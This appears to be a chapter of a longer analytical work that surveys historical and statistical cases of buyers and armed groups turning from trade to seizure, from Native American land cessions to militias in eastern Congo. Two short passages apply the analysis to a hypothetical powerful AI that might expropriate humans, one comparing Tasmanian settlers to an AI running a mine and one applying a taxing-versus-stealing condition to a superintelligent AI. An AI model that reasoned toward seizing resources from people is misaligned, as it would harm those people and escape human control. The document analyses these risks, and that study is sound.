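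## Historical cases of traders and buyers who turned to force

Many people who seized land or wealth had been paying for it a few years earlier. They usually wanted it about as much as before, so we need to ask in each case what else changed shortly before they stopped buying.

### Paying for Native American land

The United States took little Native American land by direct force and paid at least something for most of the rest, even after it became much stronger. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) explains this with a model in which the price of land depends on what each side expects from a war, because neither side will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than fighting.

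Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the tribe living there, and that a war would cost each side 20. If the settlers have an even chance of winning, a war is worth 30 to them, so they would pay up to 70 for the valley. The tribe can expect 10 from a war and won't sell for less. Any price between 10 and 70 is better for both than war. If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90%, a war is worth 70 to them and they will pay at most 30. The tribe now expects a war to leave it 14 worse off, so it may have to accept almost nothing for the valley.

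Military strength therefore lowers the price before it causes any fighting. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested this idea on the treaties and concluded that the government used its superior strength to pay less.

Two other changes can together lead to war in this example, though neither is enough alone. Suppose first that soldiers now do the fighting and taxpayers bear most of the expense, so that a war costs the settlers only 2. War is then worth 88 to them, and they will spend no more than 12 on getting the valley peacefully. If it also costs 15 just to find chiefs who can speak for the whole tribe and to agree on a boundary, the settlers prefer war. Settlers who paid for their own war would accept that 15 and still offer up to 15 for the land. Even with taxpayers bearing most of the expense of war, the settlers would still buy if negotiating cost only 5.

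Anderson and McChesney thought both changes happened. They counted treaties and battles by decade, and John Tierney summarised the result in a *New York Times* column quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and they multiplied after the Civil War while treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period a little earlier, at about 1830.

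Their main explanation is the growth of a standing army. Militiamen had to leave their own farms and risk their own lives, so they had good reason to prefer buying to fighting. In passages quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, Anderson and McChesney described professional soldiers as a class whose "personal welfare increases with warfare", even when the country as a whole loses by it. Settlers and railway companies could also lobby Washington for a campaign that other people would pay for and fight.

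Writers who summarise the argument disagree about which war produced this army. Tierney names the Mexican War of 1846–48, while the Independent Institute and The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* name the end of the Civil War in 1865. The counts of battles and treaties fit the earlier date for the turn to force, because battles had overtaken treaties well before 1865, and the later date for the surge that followed. The US had regular troops before either war. *Named Campaigns*, the US Army's list, records regulars fighting the Creeks beside militia and volunteers in 1814, and the army fought a long war against the Seminoles from 1835 to 1842. It had about 8,500 men in 1845, about 16,000 in 1860 and more than 50,000 shortly after the Civil War. The burden of using force is better understood as falling for settlers in stages than as changing at a single date.

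Land also became harder to buy as the frontier moved west. Most eastern tribes farmed, and their neighbours recognised their boundaries. On the Great Plains, government agents met mounted peoples who followed the bison and lived in bands without a single ruler. *Reconstructing the Great Plains* (Hämäläinen, 2016) describes agents who struggled to identify leaders and thought that "wandering tribes" had no idea of territory.

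In treaties of 1851 and 1853, the US government recognised large tribal territories in return for safe passage along the Platte and Arkansas rivers. But the tribes needed the same valleys for water, shelter and grass, and more than a hundred thousand migrants had come through by 1861. That year a minority of Cheyenne and Arapaho chiefs accepted a reservation less than one-thirteenth the size of their earlier territory. The Dog Soldiers, a militant Cheyenne band, rejected the agreement as unlawful and kept fighting. The government had paid chiefs who could not commit the rest of their people to the agreement.

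Hämäläinen's account also complicates the idea that the wars happened because force was easy to use. In 1861 the government had only about a dozen forts in the region, and he argues that it relied on raw violence because it was too weak to keep order any other way. In 1865 and again in 1867 it resumed negotiations and tried to buy peace, before a winter campaign in 1868 broke the resistance. The two tribes had only about 5,000 people in total, but they lived on the railway's planned route.

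The treaty counts are also less informative after 1871, when Congress ended treaty-making with tribes. It did so largely because the House of Representatives wanted a say in Indian affairs, which treaties left to the Senate. Later land transfers were made by statute or presidential order, so a count of treaties would omit them, even though some followed negotiations.

### Treaties signed under threat

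The legal scholar Eric Kades raises the more serious objection in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*. He calls the choice between raid and trade "a false dichotomy" and argues that American officials obtained treaties by mixing bargaining with bribes, fraud and threats in whatever combination got the land most cheaply.

In 1809 the Miami refused to sell land in Indiana for less than Americans charged each other. The territory's governor, William Henry Harrison, replied that he would "extinguish the council fire", which Kades takes as a polite threat of war. In 1820 Andrew Jackson bluntly threatened to destroy the Choctaw nation. Officials bribed chiefs from nearly every tribe that sold land. The Kaskaskias had only 30 members left when they ceded southern Illinois in 1803. James Gadsden, who helped negotiate a treaty with the Seminoles in 1823, admitted that the Seminoles would never have agreed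 if they had not believed the United States could force them.

The government also kept prices low by keeping other buyers out. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that private citizens could not buy land directly from tribes. The government was therefore the only bidder, and it could play tribes, and factions within them, against each other. Waiting for a better offer was also risky. Settlers on neighbouring land brought disease and drove away the game, so a hunting ground became much less valuable to the tribe before anyone had taken it.

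For the Choctaws, turning down a deal could mean war, so many treaties in the count were closer to seizure than to trade. Anderson and McChesney's model partly implies this, since the threat of war sets its prices. Their counts show that fighting became more common, but a decade with many treaties and few battles may still have involved a lot of seizure.

Kades nevertheless agrees that open war was rare, which he attributes to the losses and expense it brought. King Philip's War of 1675–76 damaged more than half of Plymouth Colony's towns and killed one in twelve of its men. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying the land would cost less than driving its owners off. Kades concludes that the colonists would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had been less expensive. He notes that French traders had a further reason for restraint, because they needed Native trappers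 to supply them with furs. They lived more peacefully with the tribes than British farmers, who wanted to clear the forest.

### Cherokee removal

The Cherokees of Georgia and the neighbouring states had treaties, farms and, from 1827, a written constitution. Their government and boundaries would have been easy to identify, but the government had decided to sell no more land.

Prospectors found gold in Cherokee territory at the end of the 1820s, and cotton growers wanted the fields. Georgia extended its laws over the territory. In 1830 Congress gave President Andrew Jackson the power and money to exchange land west of the Mississippi for tribal land in the existing states. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force among the Cherokees, but neither the state nor Jackson acted on the ruling. Georgia surveyed the farms and gave them to white citizens by lottery.

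In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed the Treaty of New Echota, which sold all the Cherokee Nation's eastern land for $5 million. The elected Cherokee government protested that the signers had no authority, but the Senate ratified the treaty. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. By a common estimate, around 4,000 people died. A count of treaties and battles would record New Echota as a treaty, even though soldiers removed the Cherokees by force.

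This seizure came after the land had become more valuable and the Cherokees had lost the outside powers that once made them worth courting, and unclear ownership cannot explain it. British forces had left the region in 1815, and Spain gave up Florida a few years later. Jackson's fear that they would return gave him another motive. In *Andrew Jackson's Indian Policy*, Prucha quotes him arguing that white settlers in Chickasaw and Choctaw country would strengthen the defence of the lower Mississippi.

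The Cherokees lost their land even though they had adopted much of their neighbours' law and farming. Assadi expects owners to respect each other's property because each fears losing their own next, but a Georgian who won a Cherokee farm in the land lottery had little reason for that fear. American law already treated tribal land as a separate kind of property, so taking it put no white owner's title in doubt.

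### Tasmania

British settlers in Tasmania never signed a treaty or paid for land. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island when the British arrived in 1803. In the first years the two groups did some trading as well as fighting, especially on the northern coast, where seal hunters traded dogs and flour for skins but also abducted women.

During the 1820s the colonial population grew more than fourfold, to about 24,000, and graziers spread their sheep over the open grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. This expansion led to the main war, which killed more than 200 colonists and certainly several hundred Aboriginal people, with many deaths unrecorded. The governor declared martial law in 1828. In 1830 he sent some 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the remaining bands into a corner, but they captured only two people.

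Resistance by a few hundred people had made force expensive, and the government turned to persuasion. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled the island and talked most of the survivors into leaving, apparently with promises that they could return. The government moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died. By 1847 only 47 were left. (Tasmania's present Aboriginal community descends largely from women who had lived with the sealers.)

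The Tasmanian case is about the closest these histories come to total expropriation. The settlers wanted grass and had convicts to do the work, so they had no commercial reason to keep the Aboriginal population alive. They were in a similar position to the AI that can run the zinc mine with its own machines. The Aboriginal Tasmanians had few guns, no rival empire to ally with, and nowhere else to go. They could still inflict losses on the settlers for a while, but they supplied no goods or labor that they could threaten to withhold.

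### The Dutch company and the nutmeg islands

Two trading companies went from buying to conquest, though they wanted different things. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, wanted to control the world's nutmeg supply, which then came only from the tiny Banda Islands in what is now Indonesia. The company could buy nutmeg there fairly easily, but it could not as easily buy the exclusive right to do so.

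Controlling the whole supply was worth much more than competing for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several companies compete to buy 100 sacks at 5 each and resell them in Europe at 8, making 300 between them. A single company that controlled the whole supply might pay 1 a sack, ship only 60 sacks and sell them at 20, making 1,140. Contracts alone will not produce that result, because any grower can earn more by selling secretly to someone who pays more.

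In rough outline, some Bandanese leaders signed contracts promising the Dutch East India Company all their nutmeg at fixed prices, but growers went on selling to English, Javanese and Malay traders, who offered better terms and brought rice that the islands needed. In 1609 islanders ambushed and killed a Dutch admiral who had come to negotiate while his men were building a fort. The English set up posts on two of the smaller islands.

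In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded with around 2,000 men, including Japanese mercenaries, who beheaded some forty of the leading islanders. Only about a thousand of perhaps 15,000 inhabitants remained on the islands. The rest had died in the fighting, starved, fled or been shipped away as slaves. The company divided the groves into plots for Dutch planters, who brought in enslaved workers and had to sell their whole crop to the company.

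The company's charter from the Dutch government let it raise soldiers, build forts and make war, so Coen did not have to persuade anyone else to fight. Sending a letter home and getting an answer could take well over a year. That delay explains his methods better than his aim, because the directors had wanted control of the islands for years. They later criticised his severity but kept the islands.

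The same company behaved very differently in Japan. From 1641 the shogun's government confined its traders to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, searched their ships and made them travel to the capital to pay their respects. The traders put up with this for two centuries. They were probably no less greedy than the Dutch in Banda, but Japan's rulers could have expelled or killed them at any time, and there was no small, undefended grove they could seize to secure the trade.

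### The English company in Bengal

In 1686 the English East India Company sent ships and soldiers against the Mughal Empire to get better trading terms. It lost, had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees, and then went back to buying cloth.

The empire weakened after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. Bengal's governors, the nawabs, ruled more or less independently, and Maratha cavalry raided the province through the 1740s. A Mughal decree of 1717 exempted the company's goods from customs duties. Company employees abused the exemption to trade tax-free on their own account, which cost the nawab revenue and undercut Indian merchants.

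War with France turned the quarrel into open conflict. The English began strengthening their fort at Calcutta against a French attack, and in 1756 the new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, ordered them to stop. When they did not, he captured the city. The company could strike back because it already had troops in southern India, where it had been fighting the French. Robert Clive retook Calcutta, seized the nearby French settlement and joined a plot by the nawab's own bankers and generals. In June 1757, Clive's force of about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, defeated the nawab's far larger army at Plassey after the commander Mir Jafar held much of it back.

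Mir Jafar became nawab and promised the company more than £1 million. Clive received £234,000. The conquered province was now paying for its own conquest, so expense, one of the usual reasons to stop, no longer applied. In 1763 a later nawab, Mir Qasim, tried to end the unfair competition by abolishing internal duties for everyone. This would have ended the advantage that the company's employees had in their private trade, and the dispute led to another war. After its victory at Buxar in 1764, the company obtained from the emperor the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

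From 1765 the East India Company could use taxes from Bengal to buy the Bengali cloth it had once paid for in silver. It might still have paid a weaver for his cloth, but the money came from the weaver's own province.

The directors in London mostly wanted dividends and distrusted expensive wars. Their letters took about six months to reach their agents, who stood to make fortunes. This delay mattered more than it had in Banda, because the agents wanted something their employers had not clearly asked for.

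During the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which may have killed several million people, the company kept collecting taxes and in some districts pressed harder for them. Olson would have expected it to protect a territory it now taxed. One reason it did not may be that its officials there often planned to go home rich within a few years, and so did not share the company's lasting interest in Bengal.

### Raids on China when markets closed

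Farmers in China and herders on the steppe to the north traded and fought for more than two thousand years. The herders had horses and hides to sell and wanted grain, cloth, tea and metal goods. In a 1989 book on peace, war and trade along the Great Wall, the historians Sechin Jagchid and Van Jay Symons argued that nomads raided mainly when Chinese courts refused to trade.

In the 1540s the Mongol leader Altan Khan repeatedly asked the Ming court to open markets for trade. Officials refused and had some of his envoys killed, and in 1550 he raided as far as the outskirts of Beijing. The court opened horse markets in 1551, closed them the following year, and suffered nearly two more decades of raids. In 1571, under a new emperor, it gave Altan a title and regular markets. Large raids on his part of the frontier then mostly stopped.

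In an earlier case, the Han court began sending silk and grain to the Xiongnu, a powerful steppe confederation, in 198 BC, but the Xiongnu kept raiding. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield argues that steppe rulers used raids to extract better terms. If he is right, some of what looks like trade was payment for being left alone, and the Han court's position was a little like that of the Choctaws.

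Bai and Kung (2011), in *Climate Shocks and Sino-nomadic Conflict*, used Chinese records of droughts and floods to estimate rainfall over more than two thousand years, and found that nomads attacked settled Chinese regions more often when there was less rain. Research on this subject usually measures drought as the share of years in each decade with a recorded drought disaster, according to Oxford University Press.

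A drought kills animals, so herders have less to eat and earn less from herding or trade even if every market stays open. Their position resembles that of the less productive side in the contest model, which puts more into arms. The drought evidence supports the idea that poor alternatives encourage seizure, but it does not directly test Jagchid and Symons's claim about refused trade. Drought could also have affected the Chinese side, by leaving garrisons short of food or making officials less willing to sell grain.

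Weak defence seems to have mattered separately. Chen (2015), in *Climate shocks, dynastic cycles and nomadic conquests*, found that outright conquests of China were more likely during droughts and the longer a Chinese dynasty had been in place. Chen uses a dynasty's age as a sign of declining strength. *Climate Shocks, Political Institutions, and Nomadic Invasions in Early Modern East Asia* adds that centralised societies can organise larger plundering expeditions after a bad shock, but have little reason to plunder in moderate years, when they can collect regular taxes instead.

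Drought can also break up cooperation by changing its timing. McGuirk and Nunn (2024), in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa*, describe herders and farmers who traditionally share land. Farmers grow crops in the wet season, and herders graze their animals there in the dry season. When the rains fail, the herders have to move early and arrive before the harvest. The two groups then need the same field at the same time, though neither has become more hostile or acquisitive.

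### Smugglers who became pirates and then merchants again

On the Ming coast, merchants turned from trade to force and later back to trade. The dynasty banned private sea trade in 1368, but officials widely tolerated it. By the 1540s, more than 130 Chinese merchant groups were trading from offshore islands, some with armed crews of several thousand. Profits were high. A few decades later, raw silk that cost 100 silver liang near the lower Yangzi could sell for 500 in the Philippines.

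Then the court began to enforce the ban. Ming forces sank more than 1,200 boats and killed hundreds of smugglers in 1548 and 1549, and they stopped merchants from landing. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014) found that pirate attacks rose from about one a year to more than 30 a year between 1550 and 1567. Most of the pirates had been merchants. The court legalised private trade in 1567, and attacks fell back to their old level. A governor of Fujian province observed that the same people traded when the market was open and turned to piracy when it closed.

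To check whether the ban was responsible, Kung and Ma compared 33 coastal prefectures from 1371 to 1640. If blocked trade caused the attacks, places with more to trade should have suffered more of them. The increase in attacks was 1.3 times greater in silk-producing prefectures, which did not stand out before 1550 or after 1567. Silk towns might also have been richer targets, so Kung and Ma used the share of land with loamy soil, which suits the mulberry trees that silkworms feed on, to predict where silk was produced. The result held, including after they allowed for famines, naval garrisons, the arrival of European ships and the land's suitability for grain.

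Open markets were probably not the only cause of peace. Ming generals won a series of victories over the pirates in the early 1560s, so by 1567 piracy was more dangerous as well as less necessary. The case is still better evidence than most single histories, because the merchants already had ships and weapons before 1550 and used them mainly for trade while trade was possible.

### The cases side by side

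| Case | What made taking more attractive | Holders' power to resist | Who bore the cost of force | Was peaceful acquisition possible? | Did the taker need the holders' work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great Plains | Gold, migrant routes, the railway | Strong at first, then falling | Taxpayers | Yes, but agreements were hard to make and keep | No |
| Cherokees | Gold and cotton land | Weakened by loss of European allies | Taxpayers | Owners refused to sell | No |
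| Tasmania | Pasture for sheep | Costly for a time, but small numbers | Settlers and the colonial government | The British never tried to buy | No |
| Banda | A nutmeg monopoly | Weak against a large fleet | The company | Nutmeg yes, monopoly no | No, it used enslaved workers |
| Bengal | Tax revenue and private fortunes | Weakened by Mughal decline and plots | The company, then Bengal itself | Yes, with disputes over duties | Yes |
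| Steppe raids | Drought, closed markets | Weaker under old dynasties | The raiders | Only when the court allowed it | Yes |
| Ming pirates | Enforcement of the trade ban | Long coast, later better defended | The pirates | Not between 1550 and 1567 | Yes |

Most of the conquests involved a richer prize or weaker resistance, but the people in the last two rows turned to force mainly because they had lost a peaceful way to make a living. Those are also the two cases in which a change of policy restored trade, because reopening the markets gave Altan Khan and the smugglers what they had originally wanted. The Bandanese had no similar concession to offer, because the Dutch wanted control of the whole supply.

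The last column is a better guide to what happened to the victims than to whether force occurred. The company needed Bengal's farmers and weavers, so it taxed them, sometimes ruinously. The holders who lost nearly everything were those whose land was more useful to the taker without them on it.

These patterns may be misleading, because nearly all the cases were included because somebody turned to force. A list of famous conquests will contain many strong attackers and weak victims. To learn how often strength leads to seizure, we would also need cases of strong traders who kept trading, but historians have written far less about uneventful trading posts than about massacres. Two examples are the Dutch in Nagasaki and the Hudson's Bay Company. The company had a royal charter and a claim to a vast territory, yet for two centuries it mostly bought furs from Native trappers whose skills it needed.

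The conditions also tended to occur together. On the Plains, the army grew, gold was found, more migrants came and the bison declined, all within about thirty years, and we can't tell from any single history how much each contributed. Bai and Kung's study is more useful here because it includes decades without raids, as is Kung and Ma's, which includes harbours that pirates left alone.

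## Statistical studies of what turns armed groups to plunder

Economists have tried to separate conditions that usually change together by studying events that changed one and had little effect on the others, such as an expansion of coffee growing in Vietnam that lowered the price of coffee in Colombia. They compare places the event affected strongly with places it barely affected. If violence rises faster in the strongly affected places, and trends in violence were similar in both groups before the event, the event probably caused the difference.

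### Coffee and oil in Colombia

In the 1990s left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were fighting a civil war in Colombia. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) tracked attacks, clashes and casualties in 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Their records came from newspapers and from Catholic priests in remote areas.

After 1997 Brazil and Vietnam exported much more coffee, and by 2003 the price Colombian growers received had fallen by about half. Dube and Vargas call this a 68% fall, but they measured it as a difference in logarithms, which exaggerates a fall. The lower price led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more casualties in the average coffee municipality, relative to places that grew no coffee.

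The likely reason is that coffee workers were earning less. An earlier draft, Dube and Vargas's *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2009), estimated that the price fall cut farm wages by 12% more in the average coffee municipality than elsewhere. Both sides recruited from among these workers, and the paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. The opportunity cost of joining an armed group, meaning the best alternative a recruit gave up, was mainly the farm wage. When that wage fell, joining became more attractive even though the groups had no more to offer than before. Dube and Vargas call this the opportunity cost effect.

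Oil had the opposite effect. Its price nearly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by a further 14% in the average oil municipality. According to the draft, wages there did not measurably change, but local government revenue rose by 5% where companies produced oil and by 23% where they transported it by pipeline. The paramilitaries could get at this money. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. Thieves also drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that Colombians called it "the flute". This is the rapacity effect, in which an increase in lootable wealth leads to more looting.

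A higher price raises both wages and loot, so its effect on violence depends on which rises more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every 100 earned from coffee, workers get 70 in wages and an armed group could seize 20. Out of every 100 earned from oil, workers get 5 and the group could seize 40. If both prices rise by half, coffee wages rise by 35 and coffee loot by only 10, while oil wages rise by 2.5 and oil loot by 20. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other exports. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, which take a lot of labor to produce, reduced violence, while higher prices for coal and gold increased it.

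Guerrillas and paramilitaries both attacked more in the coffee regions, but only paramilitaries did so in the oil regions. Dube and Vargas suggest this is because both groups can recruit in the same municipality, but a mayor is unlikely to hand the budget to both at once.

There is evidence against two other possible explanations. Ruined coffee farmers might have planted coca, which finances armed groups, but satellite images showed no extra coca in the coffee areas. Oil towns might have invited the paramilitaries in as guards, but then it is odd that paramilitary massacres and attacks on infrastructure also increased when the oil price rose.

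Most of these figures measure violence rather than theft, which limits their use here. The closest measure of theft is robberies of goods on the roads. Paramilitaries committed more of these in oil areas when the oil price was high, but the records cover only five years and a third of the municipalities. The percentages also describe rare events, since the average municipality had about one paramilitary attack every 13 years.

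### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

When there is more to loot, an armed group may prefer to settle down and tax it rather than plunder it. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied when groups did this in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas. Ten researchers spent about a week in each of 239 villages and reconstructed the history of the villages and of 411 mines since 1995.

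In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, a games console whose components required coltan. Processing firms rushed to buy the ore, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Armed groups first fought over the coltan areas, then settled at the mines, where they guarded the miners and taxed the coltan that porters carried out. Sánchez de la Sierra combined these activities into one index and found that doubling the coltan price raised the index by 0.16 standard deviations, a fairly small change. The increase occurred mostly near airstrips, because coltan leaves the region by plane.

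Gold also became much more expensive, especially after 2006. But a miner finds at most a few grams a day and can hide them by swallowing them, so armed groups could not tax the gold itself. Instead, they sold work permits at the gold mines and settled in the villages where miners' families spent the miners' earnings. They taxed people and market stalls there. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index in these villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

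In the economic models, valuables that are easy to carry attract thieves. In Congo, gold's portability also helped miners hide it, so armed groups taxed people instead of ore. This took more organisation, because a group had to know who lived in each village, and some groups carried out censuses and set up courts. By 2017 one of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 members and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It set its business tax at a rate that competed with the government's. The coltan boom, by contrast, led groups to neglect their village administrations because taxing ore at the mine was easier.

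Villagers' gains depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by livestock purchases, weddings (which are expensive) and the number of people moving in. Compared with having no settled armed group, rule by a militia raised this measure by 0.24 standard deviations, and rule by Congolese soldiers running private protection rackets raised it by 0.32. Rule by outside groups, such as those fighting for foreign ethnic interests, brought no significant gain.

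All these rulers had a reason to protect the people they taxed, so self-interest alone cannot explain the difference. Sánchez de la Sierra's model assumes that some rulers also care about their subjects. In village militias, 93% of members belonged to the chief's ethnic group, compared with fewer than a fifth in outside groups. But shared ethnicity does not explain the soldiers' behavior, since they were about as foreign to the villages as the outside groups were. Perhaps the soldiers behaved better because they answered, however loosely, to a national army.

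Militias may also have picked villages that were about to prosper. To check, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement that made several groups withdraw, and reached the same conclusion. However, the comparison is with a village that roving bandits could rob, not one under a working government.

### The same group as tax collector and plunderer

A price rise cannot cleanly test Olson's idea that bandits tax when they expect to stay and plunder when they don't. Higher prices make staying more profitable but also attract rivals who may soon drive the group out. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues found an event that cut short one group's prospects of taxing but left it armed and nearby.

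Former soldiers and militiamen from the Rwandan genocide had created the group, the FDLR. From 2005 it controlled much of Basile, a remote and hilly part of eastern Congo. Households there paid it about $65 a year in poll taxes, tolls and market fees. It ran courts, and the villages it controlled suffered about half as many attacks as others. Some village chiefs had asked it to come and provide security. During the same years, it plundered villages it did not control.

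In March 2009 about 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers launched Operation Kimia II against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The Congolese government had agreed to it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so rising violence in Basile cannot have prompted the operation. The fighters left their villages without fighting and set up camps in the surrounding forest. The army took over most of the villages but was often absent, and the FDLR began to raid the people it had been taxing. Some victims knew the raiders by name after living beside them for years.

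| In villages the FDLR had controlled | Before the operation | Change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Villages the FDLR attacked in a year | 7% | up 24 points |
| Villages with a rape | 4% | up 12 points |
| Villages with plundering | 7% | up 20 points |
| Villages with a kidnapping | 6% | up 23 points |
| Taxes each household paid to armed groups and soldiers | $67 a year | down $27 |
| Value of goods stolen from each household | $0.50 a year | up $3.50 |

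The changes in the table are relative to villages elsewhere in the region. The raids continued for four or five years, until the army established firmer control and the fighters moved away. Households lost less money overall than they had under the FDLR's taxes, even though soldiers now collected unofficial taxes. But violence got worse. Kidnappings increased so much partly because raiders forced men to carry the stolen goods.

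Henn and colleagues calculated how long an armed group must expect to hold a village before taxing it pays better than plundering it. A raid brought in goods worth $5,465 on average, and taxing a village brought in about $1,490 a month. If a raid ended all later tax revenue, taxing would pay better for a group that expected to stay more than 3.7 months. If a raid cut later taxes by only a quarter, the group would have to expect to stay more than about 15 months.

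These figures can be put into the condition Thompson derived for a superintelligent AI. If stealing is worth 5,465, taxing is worth 1,490 a month and nothing is left after a theft, the AI taxes when its monthly discount factor is at least 0.73. An AI right at that threshold would be extraordinarily impatient, valuing a dollar next year at about two cents. But a discount factor can also include the chance of losing control, so even a perfectly patient group would plunder if it had less than a 73% chance of keeping the village from one month to the next. The army had taken away the future income the FDLR was protecting, which was enough to change the group's behaviour without making it greedier or more short-sighted.

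A summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute quotes an informant from an armed group who made the same point: "The bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it."

Raids after a military defeat could have other motives. Henn and colleagues looked for signs of these.

- *Reconquest.* The FDLR made no more attempts to retake villages than before, and the increase came from villages where the army was absent.
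- *Revenge.* Raiders did not single out officials, militia members or relatives of the chief. They picked richer households, often with the help of spies in the village.
- *A general rise in violence.* Other armed groups did not attack more often.
- *Need.* The FDLR had lost most of its income, and a poorer group might rob anybody. But its attacks increased only in villages where it no longer collected regularly.

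Need is the most serious alternative explanation, because it would make the result another case of the opportunity cost effect. The evidence against it is somewhat limited, since by 2011 the FDLR had lost 90% of its villages in Basile and there were few left to compare. Interviews that Henn and colleagues held with 22 FDLR members who had been in the area help somewhat. Plunder was the motive for 42 of the 51 attacks these members described.

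This is still the closest test of the time-horizon idea, because the same fighters, with the same weapons, faced the same villagers before and after. But it covers one operation in one district, where the study sampled only 18 villages. The researchers relied on people's memories, although a public database of conflict events shows a similar rise in attacks.

### Buying the rebels off

Congo's government had earlier tried negotiation. Under the Sun City agreement, which ended the Second Congo War, rebel groups gave up territory and joined the national army in return for posts in it. Henn and colleagues found that the share of these groups' former villages controlled by the government rose from under 10% to about 50% within six years. The share of those villages with violence fell from 30% to under 10%, and plundering did not increase.

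Few armed groups had existed in eastern Congo before the agreement, but many formed afterwards, and some demanded government or army jobs. Former rebels inside the army kept their old chains of command and sometimes mutinied. Henn and colleagues think others learned from the deal that rebellion is rewarded. That is plausible, but their only evidence is the timing, and there were many other reasons for rebels to emerge in a region coming out of a war that involved nine foreign armies. The two policies also targeted different groups in different years, so comparing them can show that taking back territory need not cause plunder, but not that negotiation would have worked on the FDLR.

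Henn and colleagues conclude that force is a better choice when the government can protect the villages afterwards. Kimia II was strong enough to end the FDLR's tax revenue but not its raids. This led to more violence than if the government had defeated the group completely, or had left it alone and villagers had gone on paying it.

### Taking through the law

Governments and employers respond to some of the same conditions without using armed force. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that from 1960 to 2006, governments took over foreign oil companies' operations more often when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

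Their explanation resembles Thompson's choice between taxing and stealing. Foreign companies usually run oil fields more efficiently than the state does, and a government that seizes a field will find it harder to attract other companies. When oil is cheap, the government does better to collect royalties. When the price jumps, the immediate gain from seizure can exceed all the later losses. Strong institutions, such as courts and legislatures that can block the ruler, make seizure harder.

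This evidence isolates the effect of prices less well than the evidence from Colombia, because every country faces the same world price at once. Many of the seizures took place in the 1970s, when former colonies were claiming control of their resources and governments were copying one another. Some governments also paid compensation, which makes those seizures closer to forced sales than to theft.

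In nineteenth-century Britain, employers could use criminal law to keep workers from leaving. Under the Master and Servant laws, a worker who left before a contract ended committed a crime and could go to prison, while an employer who broke the same contract generally faced only a claim for money. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal to identify when employers in each industry needed more workers, and found that prosecutions rose when demand for labour rose. Workers could then earn more elsewhere and were more tempted to leave, and employers could either match the higher wage or prosecute those who left.

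Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875. Wages then rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and followed labour demand more closely. This suggests that employers had been holding wages below what workers could otherwise have earned.

This is less obviously seizure. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that the contracts gave workers a lower but steadier wage, so a worker who stayed through a slump on good pay and left in the next boom was breaking a bargain that had helped him. The threat of prison may have made such bargains possible. But a worker who had few other offers when he signed, or who signed because every local employer used the same terms, had little choice. Either way, these employers were prospering and did not lack honest income. They turned to coercion because labour had become more valuable and the law made coercion easy.

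### The dispute over whole countries

If falling incomes push people into armed groups, countries should have more civil wars when their export prices fall. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, assembled unusually complete data on export prices and found that price changes had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Higher prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly.

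Ciccone (2020), in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data as Bazzi and Blattman. The disagreement is mostly about how to combine the prices of a country's exports into one number. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each commodity by its share of recent exports and updated the shares every year, while Ciccone kept the shares fixed.

Suppose a country exports coffee and copper in equal amounts by value, and their price indexes stay at 100 and 200 while coffee's share of exports rises to 60%. If the shares are updated, the combined index falls by about 7%, and the data show a price shock that never happened. The shares may also have changed because people expected a war and closed the mines. Ciccone adds that researchers had to estimate many missing export figures for poor countries, which introduces further errors. Fixed shares seem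 to be the better choice.

Ciccone found that a fall in export prices over three years raised the risk of civil war in 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2007. The estimates imply that halving a country's export prices raises the chance of an outbreak in a given year by four or five percentage points. With updated export shares, as in Bazzi and Blattman's method, the increase is about three points. Unlike Ciccone's estimate, this one narrowly fails the usual test of statistical significance, but it is in the same direction, so "no effect" overstates what the method shows for these countries. However, Ciccone's result is weaker in a larger sample of 118 countries going back to 1957, where it depends on which year's export shares are used.

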